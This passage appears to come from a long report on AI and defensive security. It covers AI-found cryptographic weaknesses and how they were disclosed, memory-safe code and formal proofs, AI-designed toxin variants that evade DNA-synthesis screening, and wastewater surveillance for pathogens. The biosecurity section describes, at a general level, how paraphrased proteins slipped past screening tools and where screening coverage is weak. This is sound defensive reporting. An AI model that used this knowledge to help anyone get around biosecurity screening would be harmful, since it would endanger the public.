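People also received contradictory advice. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, who had been briefed, wrote, "Do not ignore this." Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, called the matter a strategic priority rather than a tactical emergency. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) cites experts who saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to move quickly. Meanwhile, bitcoin, which depends on cryptography,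 fell sharply.

Soghoian, a privacy and security researcher, fears that panic will lead to a rushed upgrade, without the years of planning and testing that went into fixing how old computers stored dates before the year 2000. Rushing could take important systems offline. Soghoian also understands that the experts who know the details are sworn to secrecy, so the public has to rely on guesses. Soghoian wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them speak.

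Outsiders can normally check such claims. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described improved attacks on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. The company could publish them because neither affected any system in use. In *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green explains that anyone could verify the HAWK attack by running the code for a few hours. The AES result was only a speed-up, which is much harder to check. For the December findings, the public has to rely on governments and on two companies with a commercial interest in seeming powerful. The NCSC's confirmation makes it unlikely that the companies invented or badly misunderstood the result, but it does not establish how serious the weaknesses are.

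Unlike in ordinary coordinated disclosure, the finders told the US government first, and their statement sets no date for publishing the details. The NSA might benefit from the weakness while other countries have yet to remove it. Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew, which nobody without access to classified information can answer.

The NSA may gain more control over this research. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused AI-assisted work on cryptography at the agency's request, according to *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Reuters' unnamed sources say the NSA is considering security clearances for researchers and a right to see significant findings first. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to make such decisions. In response to calls for restraint, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser said that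 slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

A long pause would also leave the replacements less thoroughly tested. Green argued in July (quoted in Willison, 2026) that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking cryptography, because the world is still choosing its new algorithms. A weakness found now requires a change of plan, rather than the additional migration that could be necessary if it were found in 2035.

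Publishing the methods before most of the world has switched would help attackers much more than it would speed up the work, so keeping them secret until then is easy to defend. Withholding the names of the algorithms becomes harder to justify as time passes. Naming them would narrow an attacker's search, but it would also let hospitals and banks decide what to replace first. Setting a public date for releasing the names would help them plan.

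### New code in safer languages

A program written in C or C++ can read or overwrite memory that it should not touch, for example by reading past the end of an image file. An attacker can use such a memory-safety flaw to steal data or take control of the machine.

Programmers can avoid most of these flaws by using Rust, a newer language whose compiler, the tool that turns source code into a working program, rejects code that could cause them. Google has tested this on a large scale in Android, where it started writing more of its new code in Rust and other memory-safe languages around 2019 and left most of the old code alone. In *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source*, from September 2024, Google reported that memory-safety flaws had fallen from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024. Its *Rust in Android*, from November 2025, reported a share below 20%.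 The number of memory-safety flaws also fell, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, so the share did not fall just because other flaws multiplied.

Leaving the old code in place worked because flaws are concentrated in new code. People gradually find and fix the mistakes in code that is otherwise left alone, and Google estimated that five-year-old code has 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. Once programmers stop adding memory-safety flaws, the total falls even if nobody rewrites the old code.

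By November 2025 Android had about five million lines of Rust, in which Google had found one potential memory-safety flaw, which it fixed before release. That is 0.2 flaws per million lines, compared with roughly 1,000 per million in its C and C++ code. The comparison is biased toward Rust, because people have had many more years to find flaws in the older code. But even if Google had missed 99 of every 100 flaws in its Rust code, the rate would be only 20 per million.

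Google's engineers also spent about 25% less time reviewing changes in Rust than in C++, and had to withdraw larger Rust changes about a quarter as often. A defense that reduces review work is unusually valuable because most AI tools for finding flaws add to it.

Rust does not prevent every mistake. Programmers can switch off some of its checks where they need direct control of memory, and the compiler will accept a program that should require a password but doesn't. Phones that no longer receive new versions of Android keep their old code.

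AI companies also hope to prevent flaws as models write the code. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, writes in *The Defender's Window* that the company has started training models to write "superhumanly secure code" and wants to eliminate some kinds of flaw from new software. Brockman gives no measurements. In a small example, GPT-5.6 Sol found 13 problems on Brockman's personal website in about 15 minutes and spent an hour fixing them. The site used an insecure version of jQuery, a common code library, and the model removed the library instead of updating it. Removing a library is much easier on a personal site than in a bank's software, where hundreds of programs may depend on it.

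### Translating old code

Google's approach relies on old flaws becoming rarer as people fix them. But stronger models can find mistakes that survived decades of human review, so there is now more reason to replace old code as well.

In 2024 DARPA announced a programme, Translating All C to Rust (TRACTOR), to automate that translation. It combines language models with traditional code analysis, and aims to match the quality and style of a skilled Rust programmer's code. Simple translation tools already existed, but they tended to reproduce C's patterns line by line and switch off Rust's checks, so any memory errors remained.

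A good translation from C to Rust needs information that C code often leaves out. The image library from the earlier example might store a picture in one place and its size in another, with nothing to show that the two belong together. A Rust programmer would normally keep them together so the program can check every access. The translator has to infer this connection from how the rest of the library uses the two values, and a wrong guess could make the library reject valid pictures or crash.

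Engineers can run the original and translated programs on the same inputs and compare the results, but this checks only the inputs they try. Even short AI-written patches in DARPA's contest often passed every test and were still wrong, and translating a whole library creates many more opportunities for such errors. When the results differ, the translation may be correct and the original may have a bug, but other software may depend on that bug. If the original lacks a permission check, a faithful translation will lack it too.

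### Proofs that software is correct

A mathematical proof can cover every possible input to a program, which testing cannot do. Programmers write a specification, a precise statement of what the software must do, and prove that the code meets it. A small program called a proof checker verifies each step. This suits AI well because a person does not have to trust the model that wrote the proof or read thousands of lines of its reasoning.

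Such proofs have been rare because they take so much work. A team in Australia completed one in 2009 for seL4, the core of an operating system. It covered about 8,700 lines of C and took around 20 person-years, including research on the methods. At that rate, a proof for a million lines would take over 2,000 person-years.

Models were poor at this until recently. Verina, a 2025 benchmark, tested them on writing code, specifications and proofs in the language Lean for 189 small programming tasks. The best general-purpose model completed fewer than 5% of the proofs on a single attempt. Models have since improved greatly at mathematics, and the newest can solve some of the field's most complex open problems, according to the US agencies' December statement. Brockman argues that models can use the same skill to verify software in a way that was intractable for people, though the post does not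 specify how much software OpenAI has verified.

If proofs became easier to produce, the specification would become the weak point. Green warns that a machine-checked proof is "highly sensitive" to how someone states the theorem, and that checking the statement often takes a human expert. If the image library's specification only forbids reading outside the file, a library that refuses to open any picture would satisfy it. Users would notice that mistake at once, but not a missing rule about who may see a private image. Even if a model also writes the specification, a person still has to read it and decide whether it covers what users need.

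A proof also depends on its assumptions. The original seL4 proof assumed that the compiler and hardware worked correctly, so a fault in either could break its guarantee. A proof of an encryption library can show that the code follows the standard exactly, which would rule out mistakes like the certificate flaw in wolfSSL. Such a proof would not have exposed the weaknesses announced in December, because they are in the mathematics that even a correct program implements.

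## Repairing the software that screens DNA orders

In 2023 researchers at Microsoft found a weakness in the software that makers of synthetic DNA use to spot dangerous orders. The weakness arose because AI tools for designing proteins had undermined an assumption behind the software. Like the weaknesses in cryptography announced in December 2026, it did not come from faulty programming. The researchers, DNA suppliers and software makers spent months repairing the software confidentially, following a procedure borrowed from computer security.

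### How suppliers check an order

A biologist who wants to study a protein can send the DNA sequence that encodes it to a supplier, which makes the DNA and ships it within days. Before making the DNA, a careful supplier checks the customer and the order. Software compares the sequence with a database of sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, the supplier works out what the DNA would do and whether the customer has a legitimate use for it.

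The DNA order is a good place for a check, because a harmful design can't hurt anyone until somebody makes it. Tessa Alexanian of the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a Geneva non-profit, makes this point in a Microsoft Research podcast. Computer security has no equivalent step, since an attacker can run an exploit as soon as they have written it.

Private organisations first wrote screening software for suppliers in the mid-2000s, and using it was voluntary, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). The software mostly checks whether an order resembles known, natural sequences. That test was reasonable while almost anything dangerous that a customer could order resembled something in nature.

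AI protein design makes the test less reliable. A protein is a chain of small units called amino acids. Their order determines the shape the chain folds into, and that shape largely determines what the protein does. AI tools can propose new chains that should fold into a chosen shape, which is useful for developing medicines. The same tools might produce a new version of a harmful protein that screening software does not recognise.

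### What the study tested

Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Bruce Wittmann, a scientist at the company, began in autumn 2023 with a single toxin. They used freely available AI tools to generate thousands of altered versions of it and asked two large suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, to screen them. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* reports that the versions passed undetected. The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, reports that four suppliers took part at this stage.

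A repair that works for one toxin may fail for others, so the team extended the test to 72 proteins. Sixty-two were toxins, mostly already controlled by governments, and 10 came from viruses. The AI tools produced 76,080 altered versions of these proteins, according to AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025). The team then ran the matching DNA sequences through four commercial screening tools. It published the results in *Science* on 2 October 2025.

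The tools flagged nearly all the proteins in their original form but missed many of the altered versions, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*. Performance varied widely, and one tool missed more than three-quarters of the potential toxins. After the repairs, the tools still missed about 3%.

The repairs concentrated on the altered versions that seemed most likely to work like the original, according to the abstract Horvitz reproduces in *The Paraphrase Project*. That priority is sensible because a supplier gains little from catching a design that would do nothing, and its staff have to investigate every false alarm.

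Nobody made any of these proteins. The team estimated which versions might still work using computer predictions, which can be wrong. Many of the designs that got past the software may have been harmless, so the study measures the software's weakness much better than it measures the danger to the public.

Employees of both suppliers and of RTX BBN, which makes screening software, co-wrote the paper. They knew enough to repair the tools quickly, but some of them were also helping to assess their own products. Outsiders need access to restricted data to repeat the work.

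### Two years of coordinated disclosure

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | Microsoft's first report, on a single toxin, goes to a few trusted people |
| One to two weeks after the discovery | Makers of the main screening tools have a first repair |
| July 2024 | The team tells the suppliers' international consortium |
| December 2024 | A public draft appears without the most sensitive details |
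| October 2025 | Science publishes the full study |

The suppliers learned of the problem early because the researchers needed their help to test it. Horvitz also shared the first report with a few contacts in government. One White House official called the problem the first zero-day in AI and biosecurity. At a workshop that October, the National Security Council's biosecurity lead advised Horvitz not to distribute the paper, according to The Tech.

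Horvitz then consulted Microsoft's security staff and set up a response team like those that handle urgent software flaws. The team had to decide whom it could safely tell. It reasoned that anyone with the skill and tools to repeat the experiment in a few hours was already close enough to the problem to be told.

Wittmann says all the major screening platforms had a fix within a week or two, but Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat* describes ten months of work. The shorter time seems to refer to the first toxin, and the longer one to developing and testing a repair for the larger set. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which has more than 40 members in 10 countries, then told its members where to get the updated software.

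Another 15 months passed before the full study appeared. Much of that time was spent deciding what to publish, which Wittmann says took far longer than the repair or the first draft. People who find a software flaw often publish full technical details within weeks of a patch. A longer wait is easier to justify in biology, where a mistake could kill many people and nobody can recall a pathogen that has begun to spread. However, suppliers outside the consortium may have gone without the warning for months.

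The researchers also received contradictory advice. Some experts thought nobody could build defenses without the data, while others thought such information should never be public. Science's peer reviewers wanted some of the details the researchers had withheld.

The compromise was to let IBBIS control access to the sensitive material, which it holds in three tiers. The first contains the altered sequences. The second adds a record of which ones the software flagged, and the third contains the computer code. The second tier is more sensitive than the first because a would-be attacker could not tell from the sequences alone which of them would pass the screening.

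Applicants tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and why they want the data. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality. Rejected applicants learn the reasons and can reply. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, the scheme also has an endowment to keep it running indefinitely and rules for releasing material once it becomes less dangerous. Microsoft believes no leading journal had formally accepted such an arrangement before.

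It is a form of differential access, like Project Glasswing, but for data instead of a model. Restricting access is easier to justify here because few people need the data, whereas thousands of organisations could make good use of a model that finds software flaws.

### Where the comparison with software breaks down

A repair to screening software can spread much faster than a patch for PHP. Many suppliers use the same few tools, and once a supplier updates its tool, the new version immediately checks every customer's orders without the customers having to install anything.

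Unlike a software patch, which protects whoever installs it, a better screening tool protects the public only if a dangerous order goes to a supplier that uses it. According to *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026), only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide, about 10%, have screening that can be identified from public information. The share of orders screened is probably much higher, because large suppliers are more likely to screen and some others may do so without announcing it, but a person with bad intentions has no reason to choose a supplier that screens.

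Competition discourages screening, which costs money and can delay an order, because a supplier that skips it can offer lower prices and faster delivery. Zakaria and colleagues point out that many suppliers in poorer countries don't object to screening but lack clear rules, money or expertise.

Defenders also cannot expect to fix every flaw in screening software, as they eventually could in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of software flaws. A typical protein has about 300 amino acids, each of one of 20 kinds, which allows 20³⁰⁰ or roughly 10³⁹⁰ combinations, compared with an estimated 10⁸⁰ particles in the observable universe. Most of those combinations would do nothing useful or harmful, but no list could cover all the dangerous ones. Screening software will therefore need to predict what an unfamiliar protein does, which an expert quoted by the Science Media Centre calls a significant future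 challenge.

The latest repair may therefore not last long. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, who also chairs the consortium, noted that the AI tools used in the study were already two years old when it came out. He would like someone to repeat the study every six months.

Suppliers do have one advantage over people who defend computers. An attacker can try an exploit thousands of times with almost no effort, often anonymously. A DNA order has a customer, a payment and a delivery address, and the supplier can report a suspicious order to the police. This makes trial and error riskier, provided that the supplier checks who its customers are.

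Developers of design tools could also help by marking their tools' output. Google DeepMind has built SynthID Bio, an early demonstration of a hidden mark in AI-designed proteins that does not impair their function, according to NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility*. A supplier that detected the mark would know that AI had produced the design, but it could infer very little from a missing mark, because anyone can use a tool that doesn't add one.

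### Tests of tools and suppliers

Zakaria and colleagues cite a follow-up study in which the repaired tools still differed in performance and had difficulty with some kinds of orders.

Another exercise tested the suppliers, not just their software. Testers ordered genetic material from a dangerous virus in the name of an invented organisation with no laboratory. Of 38 suppliers, 36 shipped it, including 12 of the 13 that belonged to the international consortium. The exercise did not depend on AI-designed proteins, so the repairs that followed Microsoft's study would not have prevented the failure. The result suggests that suppliers' judgement of orders and customers needs at least as much attention as the software.

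Sentinel Bio, which funds work on biosecurity, wants by 2030 to have more than 80% of suppliers screening both orders and customers, and 90% correctly identifying dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). Both targets look distant. In the figures from Zakaria and colleagues, which don't measure quite the same things, about 10% of suppliers had visible screening and 5% refused the test order.

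### What the law requires

In June 2026, Microsoft's *Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI* (2026) described most screening as voluntary and uneven. The same month, researchers, security experts and former White House officials called for mandatory screening in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). The US has since tightened its rules, but only for some buyers.

| Place | Position in late 2026 | Who has to comply |
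|---|---|---|
| US | National policy of 5 November 2026, fully in force from October 2027 | Recipients of federal life-science funding, who must use approved suppliers |
| UK | Government guidance from October 2024 | Nobody, as the guidance is voluntary |
| EU | Proposed law from December 2025, with adoption expected in 2027 | Nobody yet; later, all businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA in the EU |

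A 2024 American framework required federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that screened orders. According to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, its first stage was due to take effect in April 2025. In May, however, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. The replacement came 15 months after that deadline.

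The new U.S. policy on DNA screening is stricter than the original. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that suppliers will have to use screening software verified by NIST, check their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. Until now suppliers have largely vouched for themselves, but NIST will test both the software and the suppliers. The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA inside a laboratory. New synthesizers must refuse any job that a verified screening tool has not approved, with limited exceptions for offline use. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

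Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy DNA from any supplier, including those that do not screen orders. About a quarter of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding. A supplier that serves both federally and privately funded customers may decide to screen everyone, but the policy does not require it to. Two bills in Congress would extend the screening requirement to the whole market. Major American suppliers have endorsed legislation of this kind, and they have a commercial reason to, because they already pay for screening and some of their competitors do not.

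The American rules will have some effect abroad. US buyers make 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA purchases, and Mehta and Hopkins (2026) estimate in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that rules for everyone who sells to US buyers could reduce the risk from about half of global orders. The November policy will probably achieve less, since a foreign supplier can ignore it and still sell to private American customers. China has no national screening rules, though some of its largest suppliers have joined the international consortium and say they screen.

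The EU's proposal goes further than the American policy. It would require member states to audit suppliers and would allow fines of up to 5% of a company's annual global revenue. If lawmakers adopt it largely as written, the EU will have a binding rule for its whole market while the US still relies on conditions attached to research grants.

### What screening cannot do

Biosecurity experts broadly welcomed the November policy, according to a Chinese account of reporting by Science (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). Drew Endy of Stanford University called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but warned that NIST has a lot to do in little time and may not get the money for it. If the agency falls behind, suppliers could end up with a certificate that is weak evidence of how well they screen.

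Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University has a more basic objection, which is that the policy concentrates on synthetic DNA when there are other routes to a dangerous pathogen that even perfect screening would leave open. Gronvall also notes that the rules for benchtop machines apply only to new ones. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange the many machines already in laboratories, but does not require it.

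The people who repaired the software largely agree about its limits. Wittmann calls screening a powerful barrier but only one of several the world needs, and Diggans said it was "very comforting" to hear that suppliers should not be the only defense. Gronvall wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help against both natural and deliberate epidemics. Screening cannot help once a pathogen is spreading. The response then depends on how soon somebody notices it.

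## Watching wastewater for new pathogens

Biosurveillance is the regular collection of information about disease to detect outbreaks early. Most of it starts with patients, who must feel ill, see a doctor and get tested for the right disease. A new virus has no test, and doctors may mistake it for flu. Sewage can give an earlier warning because infected people shed many kinds of virus into it whether or not they see a doctor. Testing sewage can also reveal natural outbreaks, which screening DNA orders cannot prevent.

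Scientists have monitored sewage for viruses since 1939, when they identified poliovirus in it. Many programmes now use PCR, a test that copies a chosen stretch of genetic material until there is enough to measure. PCR is sensitive, but it detects only the pathogens that someone has chosen to test for. Untargeted metagenomic sequencing reads fragments of whatever genetic material is in the sample, so it can detect a virus that nobody was looking for. In *Preparing for the unknown*, Cooke argues that health systems need such methods because scientists have yet to describe most of the millions of virus species.

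### From the sewer to a warning

The Nucleic Acid Observatory began as an MIT project to build an early warning system for pandemics. It now belongs to the non-profit SecureBio, which renamed it SecureBio Detection in March 2026. It runs a sewage-monitoring network called CASPER with university laboratories and other partners. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the United States* (Justen, Rushford and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,206 samples that the network collected from 27 sites in nine states between December 2023 and December 2025. The sites serve 13 million people, about 4% of the US population.

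Samples usually come from a treatment plant, where staff or a machine may collect small amounts of sewage over 24 hours and mix them. A laboratory concentrates the viruses, extracts the genetic material and converts any RNA to DNA. A sequencing machine then produces about a billion pairs of reads. Each read is a short piece of genetic sequence, and each pair comes from the two ends of one DNA fragment.

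Software compares the reads with databases of known genomes. In one large set of sewage data from the Observatory, 55% of reads matched bacteria, 2% matched viruses and another 2% matched more complex organisms, mostly humans. The remaining 41% matched nothing. At that rate, a single sample would contain about 400 million unmatched read pairs. Most of these presumably come from harmless microbes that nobody has catalogued, so an unfamiliar sequence is not by itself a reason for alarm.

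The network needs more specific signs of danger. SecureBio's *Scaling a robust approach to pathogen early warning* describes automatic alerts for known pathogens and a separate search for signs of genetic engineering. When the software flags a read, another program looks for overlapping reads to reconstruct more of the genome it came from. An update from the Nucleic Acid Observatory (2025) mentions a tool that looks for viruses whose share of the reads is growing. Growth is a useful sign because an outbreak can double in size every few days, while most microbes in sewage are not expected to. These steps mostly involve matching and counting sequences and applying ordinary statistics, so they do not need a language model.

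AI helps more at the next step, when an expert decides whether a flagged read deserves attention. The network was producing so much data that reviewers risked falling behind on the flags. SecureBio (2026) now gives each flagged read to a frontier model, along with notes from the earlier analysis, written criteria and access to BLAST, a standard tool for searching databases of genetic sequences. The models handle the clear cases and leave the rest to people. This has cut the human workload by about 80%, so the same staff could handle about five times as many flags.

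This system is in routine use, and it relieves a bottleneck that AI has mostly made worse in open-source software. However, SecureBio's update does not give the share of real threats that the models wrongly dismiss. Such an error is more serious than a false alarm because a person may never look at the read again. SecureBio could measure this share by adding reads from known pathogens to the queue, much as DARPA planted flaws in its contest.

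### How much sequencing an early warning needs

Viruses make up a tiny part of sewage, so finding a rare one takes a very large number of sequencing reads. To estimate how many, *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses* (Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues) combines 481 samples from four earlier studies with estimates of how many local people had each of 11 viruses. For viruses that cause short infections, its statistical model estimates the share of reads that would come from a virus if 1% of the population caught it in a week.

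For the virus that causes COVID-19, the highest of these estimates was 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, or about one read in 4 million. The share is proportional to the number of infections, so if 0.1% of people caught the virus in a week, about one read in 40 million would come from it.

Suppose a laboratory sequences n reads a week, and a share s of them comes from the virus when 1% of people catch it in a week. If x% catch it, the laboratory can expect n·s·x reads from the virus that week. These add up to n·s·C, where C is the percentage of people infected so far. If the laboratory raises the alarm after 100 such reads, it needs n = 100/(s·C) reads a week to do so by the time C% have been infected. With the share above and C = 1, that is about 420 million, close to the 430 million in the study. Raising the alarm at 0.01% takes a hundred times as many, or about 43 billion reads a week.

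Grimm and colleagues converted these numbers into yearly costs for one site, using list prices for laboratory work and sequencing. Three of the four earlier studies sequenced RNA, the genetic material of the viruses below, and the costs differ greatly among those three studies.

| Virus and method | Share of people infected by the time of the alarm | Southern California | Northern California | Ohio |
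|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norovirus, untargeted | 1% | $52,200 | $86,800 | $141,000 |
| Norovirus, untargeted | 0.01% | $141,000 | $144,000 | $5.91 million |
| COVID-19 virus, untargeted | 1% | $271,000 | $144,000 | $11.8 million |
| COVID-19 virus, untargeted | 0.01% | $7.87 million | $1.98 million | over $1 billion |
| COVID-19 virus, enriched | 1% | $101,000 | $69,100 | no data |
| COVID-19 virus, enriched | 0.01% | $287,000 | $69,100 | no data |

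Norovirus is cheaper to find because it infects the gut and passes into sewage in large amounts. The differences between places remain even after the model accounts for local infection rates. Grimm and colleagues suspect that they come from the laboratories' methods and from the sewers, where rainwater may dilute the sample or viruses may decay on the way. A city planning its own system therefore cannot assume that its costs will match another city's.

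The last two rows of the table involve enrichment, which uses chemical probes to pick out genetic material from a chosen list of viruses before sequencing. Enrichment raised the estimated share of reads from the COVID-19 virus 65-fold in the Southern California study and 750,000-fold in the Northern California one, and nobody knows why the results differed. It makes monitoring affordable for the roughly 40 viruses on the list. But the main reason to use metagenomics is to find unexpected viruses, and enrichment may make those harder to find.

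The value of the extra sequencing depends on how much time it gains. If infections double every five days, an outbreak takes about 33 days to grow from 0.01% of the population to 1%. In a city of a million people, an alarm at the lower level would come after 100 infections instead of 10,000. At the Northern California rates, untargeted sequencing at one site would cost about $1.8 million a year to provide that extra month of warning.

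CASPER's typical sample of a billion read pairs falls between these two levels. With one such sample a week, the formula puts the alarm at about 0.4% of the population using the Northern California estimate and 1.7% using the Southern California one. CASPER may do better in practice, because laboratories have improved their methods since the samples in the RNA studies were taken, between 2020 and 2022. A laboratory also needs far fewer than 100 reads to recognise a virus already in its database.

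### What the networks have found

CASPER's first detection of wild measles came from a single infected person in an area of more than a million people. By March 2026 the network had detected measles 21 times, according to SecureBio. It had also found mumps near an international airport. The sequence exactly matched a vaccine strain that the US does not use, so the virus probably came from a traveller who had recently been vaccinated abroad. A later sample contained ordinary mumps.

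Detecting a single case doesn't mean the network would detect most single cases. If measles were as rare in sewage as the COVID-19 virus was in the Northern California study, one new case among a million people would produce an average of 0.02 reads in a sample of a billion, so the laboratory would nearly always find nothing. It may have detected this case because people with measles shed more virus into sewage, because its methods were better, or because it was lucky. SecureBio says it would need to know how many cases it missed to judge its sensitivity.

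In a separate investigation in Wisconsin, wastewater monitoring identified only one of the state's two unrelated measles cases in February 2026 (Shafer, 2026, *Genotype-Specific Detection of Measles Virus Using Wastewater Surveillance*). Two cases are too few to estimate a detection rate, but the missed case shows that a negative sample does not prove that a disease is absent.

The company Biobot Analytics ran a larger trial with Baylor College of Medicine during the 2026 football World Cup. For ten weeks, it monitored 14 sites representing about 14 million people, enriching samples for more than 3,000 viruses. *A National Viral Radar for a Global Mass Gathering* (Matus and Harrison, 2026) reports 983 viral species, of which 133 matter to human health. The system detected measles in places with no reported cases, but no Ebola, although a large outbreak was under way in the Democratic Republic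 of Congo. In Houston, COVID-19 virus levels in sewage closely tracked emergency department visits.

That agreement with hospital records is good evidence that the method measures real infections. But all these detections were of known viruses, so the networks have yet to detect a new one before doctors do, which is the purpose that justifies their cost.

### Models trained on sewage

A model can learn to predict the next piece of a genetic sequence, much as a language model learns to predict the next piece of a text. Liu, Jaghouar and colleagues (2025) trained METAGENE-1, a 7-billion-parameter model of this kind, on more than 1.5 trillion letters of genetic sequence, mostly from sewage in California and Missouri. The Nucleic Acid Observatory supplied the data and helped develop the model. METAGENE-1 is a research prototype, and it was tested on prepared sets of sequences rather than by monitoring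 an outbreak.

In the main test, METAGENE-1 had to separate reads of viruses that infect humans from other reads. Liu and colleagues trained it on 1,600 labelled examples and tested it on 2,000 new ones, and repeated this for four batches of sewage data. It scored 93 on average, on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The best of four other genetic models scored 88.

The labels in this test came from older software that matches reads to known viral genomes. The test therefore showed that METAGENE-1 can largely reproduce that software's answers, which is useful if the model is faster or more flexible. The test could not show whether the model recognises a virus that is missing from the databases.

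A model with a score of 93 would also wrongly flag many reads when nearly all of them are harmless. If a test has equal numbers of harmful and harmless reads and the model makes both kinds of error equally often, a score of 93 means it misclassifies about 3.5% of reads. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 35 million harmless read pairs in a sample of a billion. The model could still help rank reads that other software has flagged, but it would make too many errors to raise alarms on its own.

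Liu and colleagues also tested whether METAGENE-1 could detect unusual material without any labels. They took 5,000 sequences each from sewage, the human genome, the mouse genome and a random generator, and measured how badly the model predicted each one. Its average error was 1.2 for sewage and between 5.2 and 5.8 for the others. Flagging any sequence with an error above 3 as an anomaly separated the groups well, with scores of 0.91 to 0.94 out of 1.

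This was an early and fairly easy test. The sewage sequences came from the model's own training data. The rule also treated human DNA as an anomaly, but sewage always contains human DNA, so a real monitoring system using this rule would raise false alarms every day. A more informative test would leave a real virus out of the training data, add its reads to new sewage samples in realistic amounts, and count detections and false alarms.

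The developers also considered whether METAGENE-1 could help someone design a pathogen. They judged the risk minimal because the model handles only short sequences and was built for detection. They released it for anyone to download, but say that larger versions would need thorough safety tests first.

*Анализ сточных вод и искусственный интеллект помогут раньше выявлять вспышки инфекций* (Хусаинов, 2026) reports that Scripps Research in the US has received two grants, worth $2 million in total, partly to develop AI that forecasts outbreaks by combining sewage data with other information. The research has no results to judge yet.

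Aircraft wastewater is an obvious source to add because passengers can carry a new virus between continents in a day. SecureBio, the biotechnology company Ginkgo and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) have sequenced it, and human viruses made up a much larger share of the reads than in city sewage, which would make them cheaper to find. *Metagenomic sequencing of composite airplane wastewater for surveillance of emerging viruses* (McLaren, 2026) explains that detection can depend less on whose waste a laboratory samples than on how many other microbes obscure the virus.

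Data sources will be hard to combine if they disagree. *Multimodal genomic surveillance for respiratory pathogens at four U.S. international airports* (O'Connor, 2026) compared airport air with aircraft wastewater, swabs from travellers and national patient data. Flu in the air samples rose and fell with the national figures (a correlation of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement) but much less closely with the wastewater (0.48). For the COVID-19 virus, the sources showed no significant correlation, perhaps partly because 98% of the air samples tested positive and so hardly varied. An AI model trained on such data would have to learn which source is most reliable for each disease.

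### What has to happen after the alarm

During the World Cup, Biobot found rubella at one site. The amount of virus stayed level from week to week, unlike in an outbreak, and the sequence matched a strain from a vaccine or a laboratory tool. Several scientists reviewed the data, and a web search then showed that a facility in the area produced rubella materials. Biobot concluded that the virus had most likely come from there, though it had no PCR test for rubella in wastewater to confirm this. SecureBio similarly detected a genetically engineered virus that turned out to be from vaccine research.

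In both cases the sequencing was right, but the public was in no danger. A health department that had warned residents immediately would have looked foolish, and residents might have ignored its next warning. Even rare false alarms add up across a network. If 27 sites each send one sample a week and 1% of samples cause a false alarm, officials will have to deal with about 14 a year.

Matus and Harrison write that Biobot took less than 12 hours on average to tell its partners about a worrying detection, but that the partners often did not know what to do with the information. These partners asked how far to trust a faint signal and how to explain the uncertainty to the public. The two conclude that the response now needs investment more than the technology does. Finding more problems, as with software flaws, helps little if nobody has the authority or the staff to act on them.

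A useful response would begin by confirming the result with a second test and finding out who is infected. PCR is better than sequencing for this because laboratories can run it quickly on a large scale once they know what to look for. SecureBio is discussing how to get a reliable PCR test sooner after a new threat is identified. Meanwhile, officials could warn hospitals, trace contacts and ask vaccine developers to start work.

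Defenders against pathogens have more time to react than software maintainers, but their remedies take much longer. Attackers were exploiting the WordPress flaw within hours of the patch, but cPanel wrote a patch for a different flaw in only about a day. CASPER's fastest warning came seven days after sampling. In that week, an outbreak that doubles every five days grows from 100 infections to about 260. SecureBio thinks it could cut the delay to five days, and eventually to three with much more money. In three days, the same outbreak would grow to about 150 infections.

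A vaccine is the biological counterpart of a patch, and the first COVID-19 vaccines reached the public about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome. An extra month of warning would not have sped up their development, but everyone could have had them a month sooner. Until then, the warning would mainly have helped hospitals and testing laboratories prepare. Health officials have an advantage over software maintainers because announcing an outbreak does not help the virus the way publishing a patch can help an attacker.

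Early warning also requires continuous monitoring, even in years when nothing happens, and its funding is uncertain. In 2025 the Nucleic Acid Observatory received $3.03 million from the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) to expand to three large sequencing runs a week, each producing about 25 billion read pairs. By Grimm and colleagues' more favourable estimate, the three runs could cover fewer than two sites in enough depth to detect a virus like the one that causes COVID-19 at 0.01% of the population.

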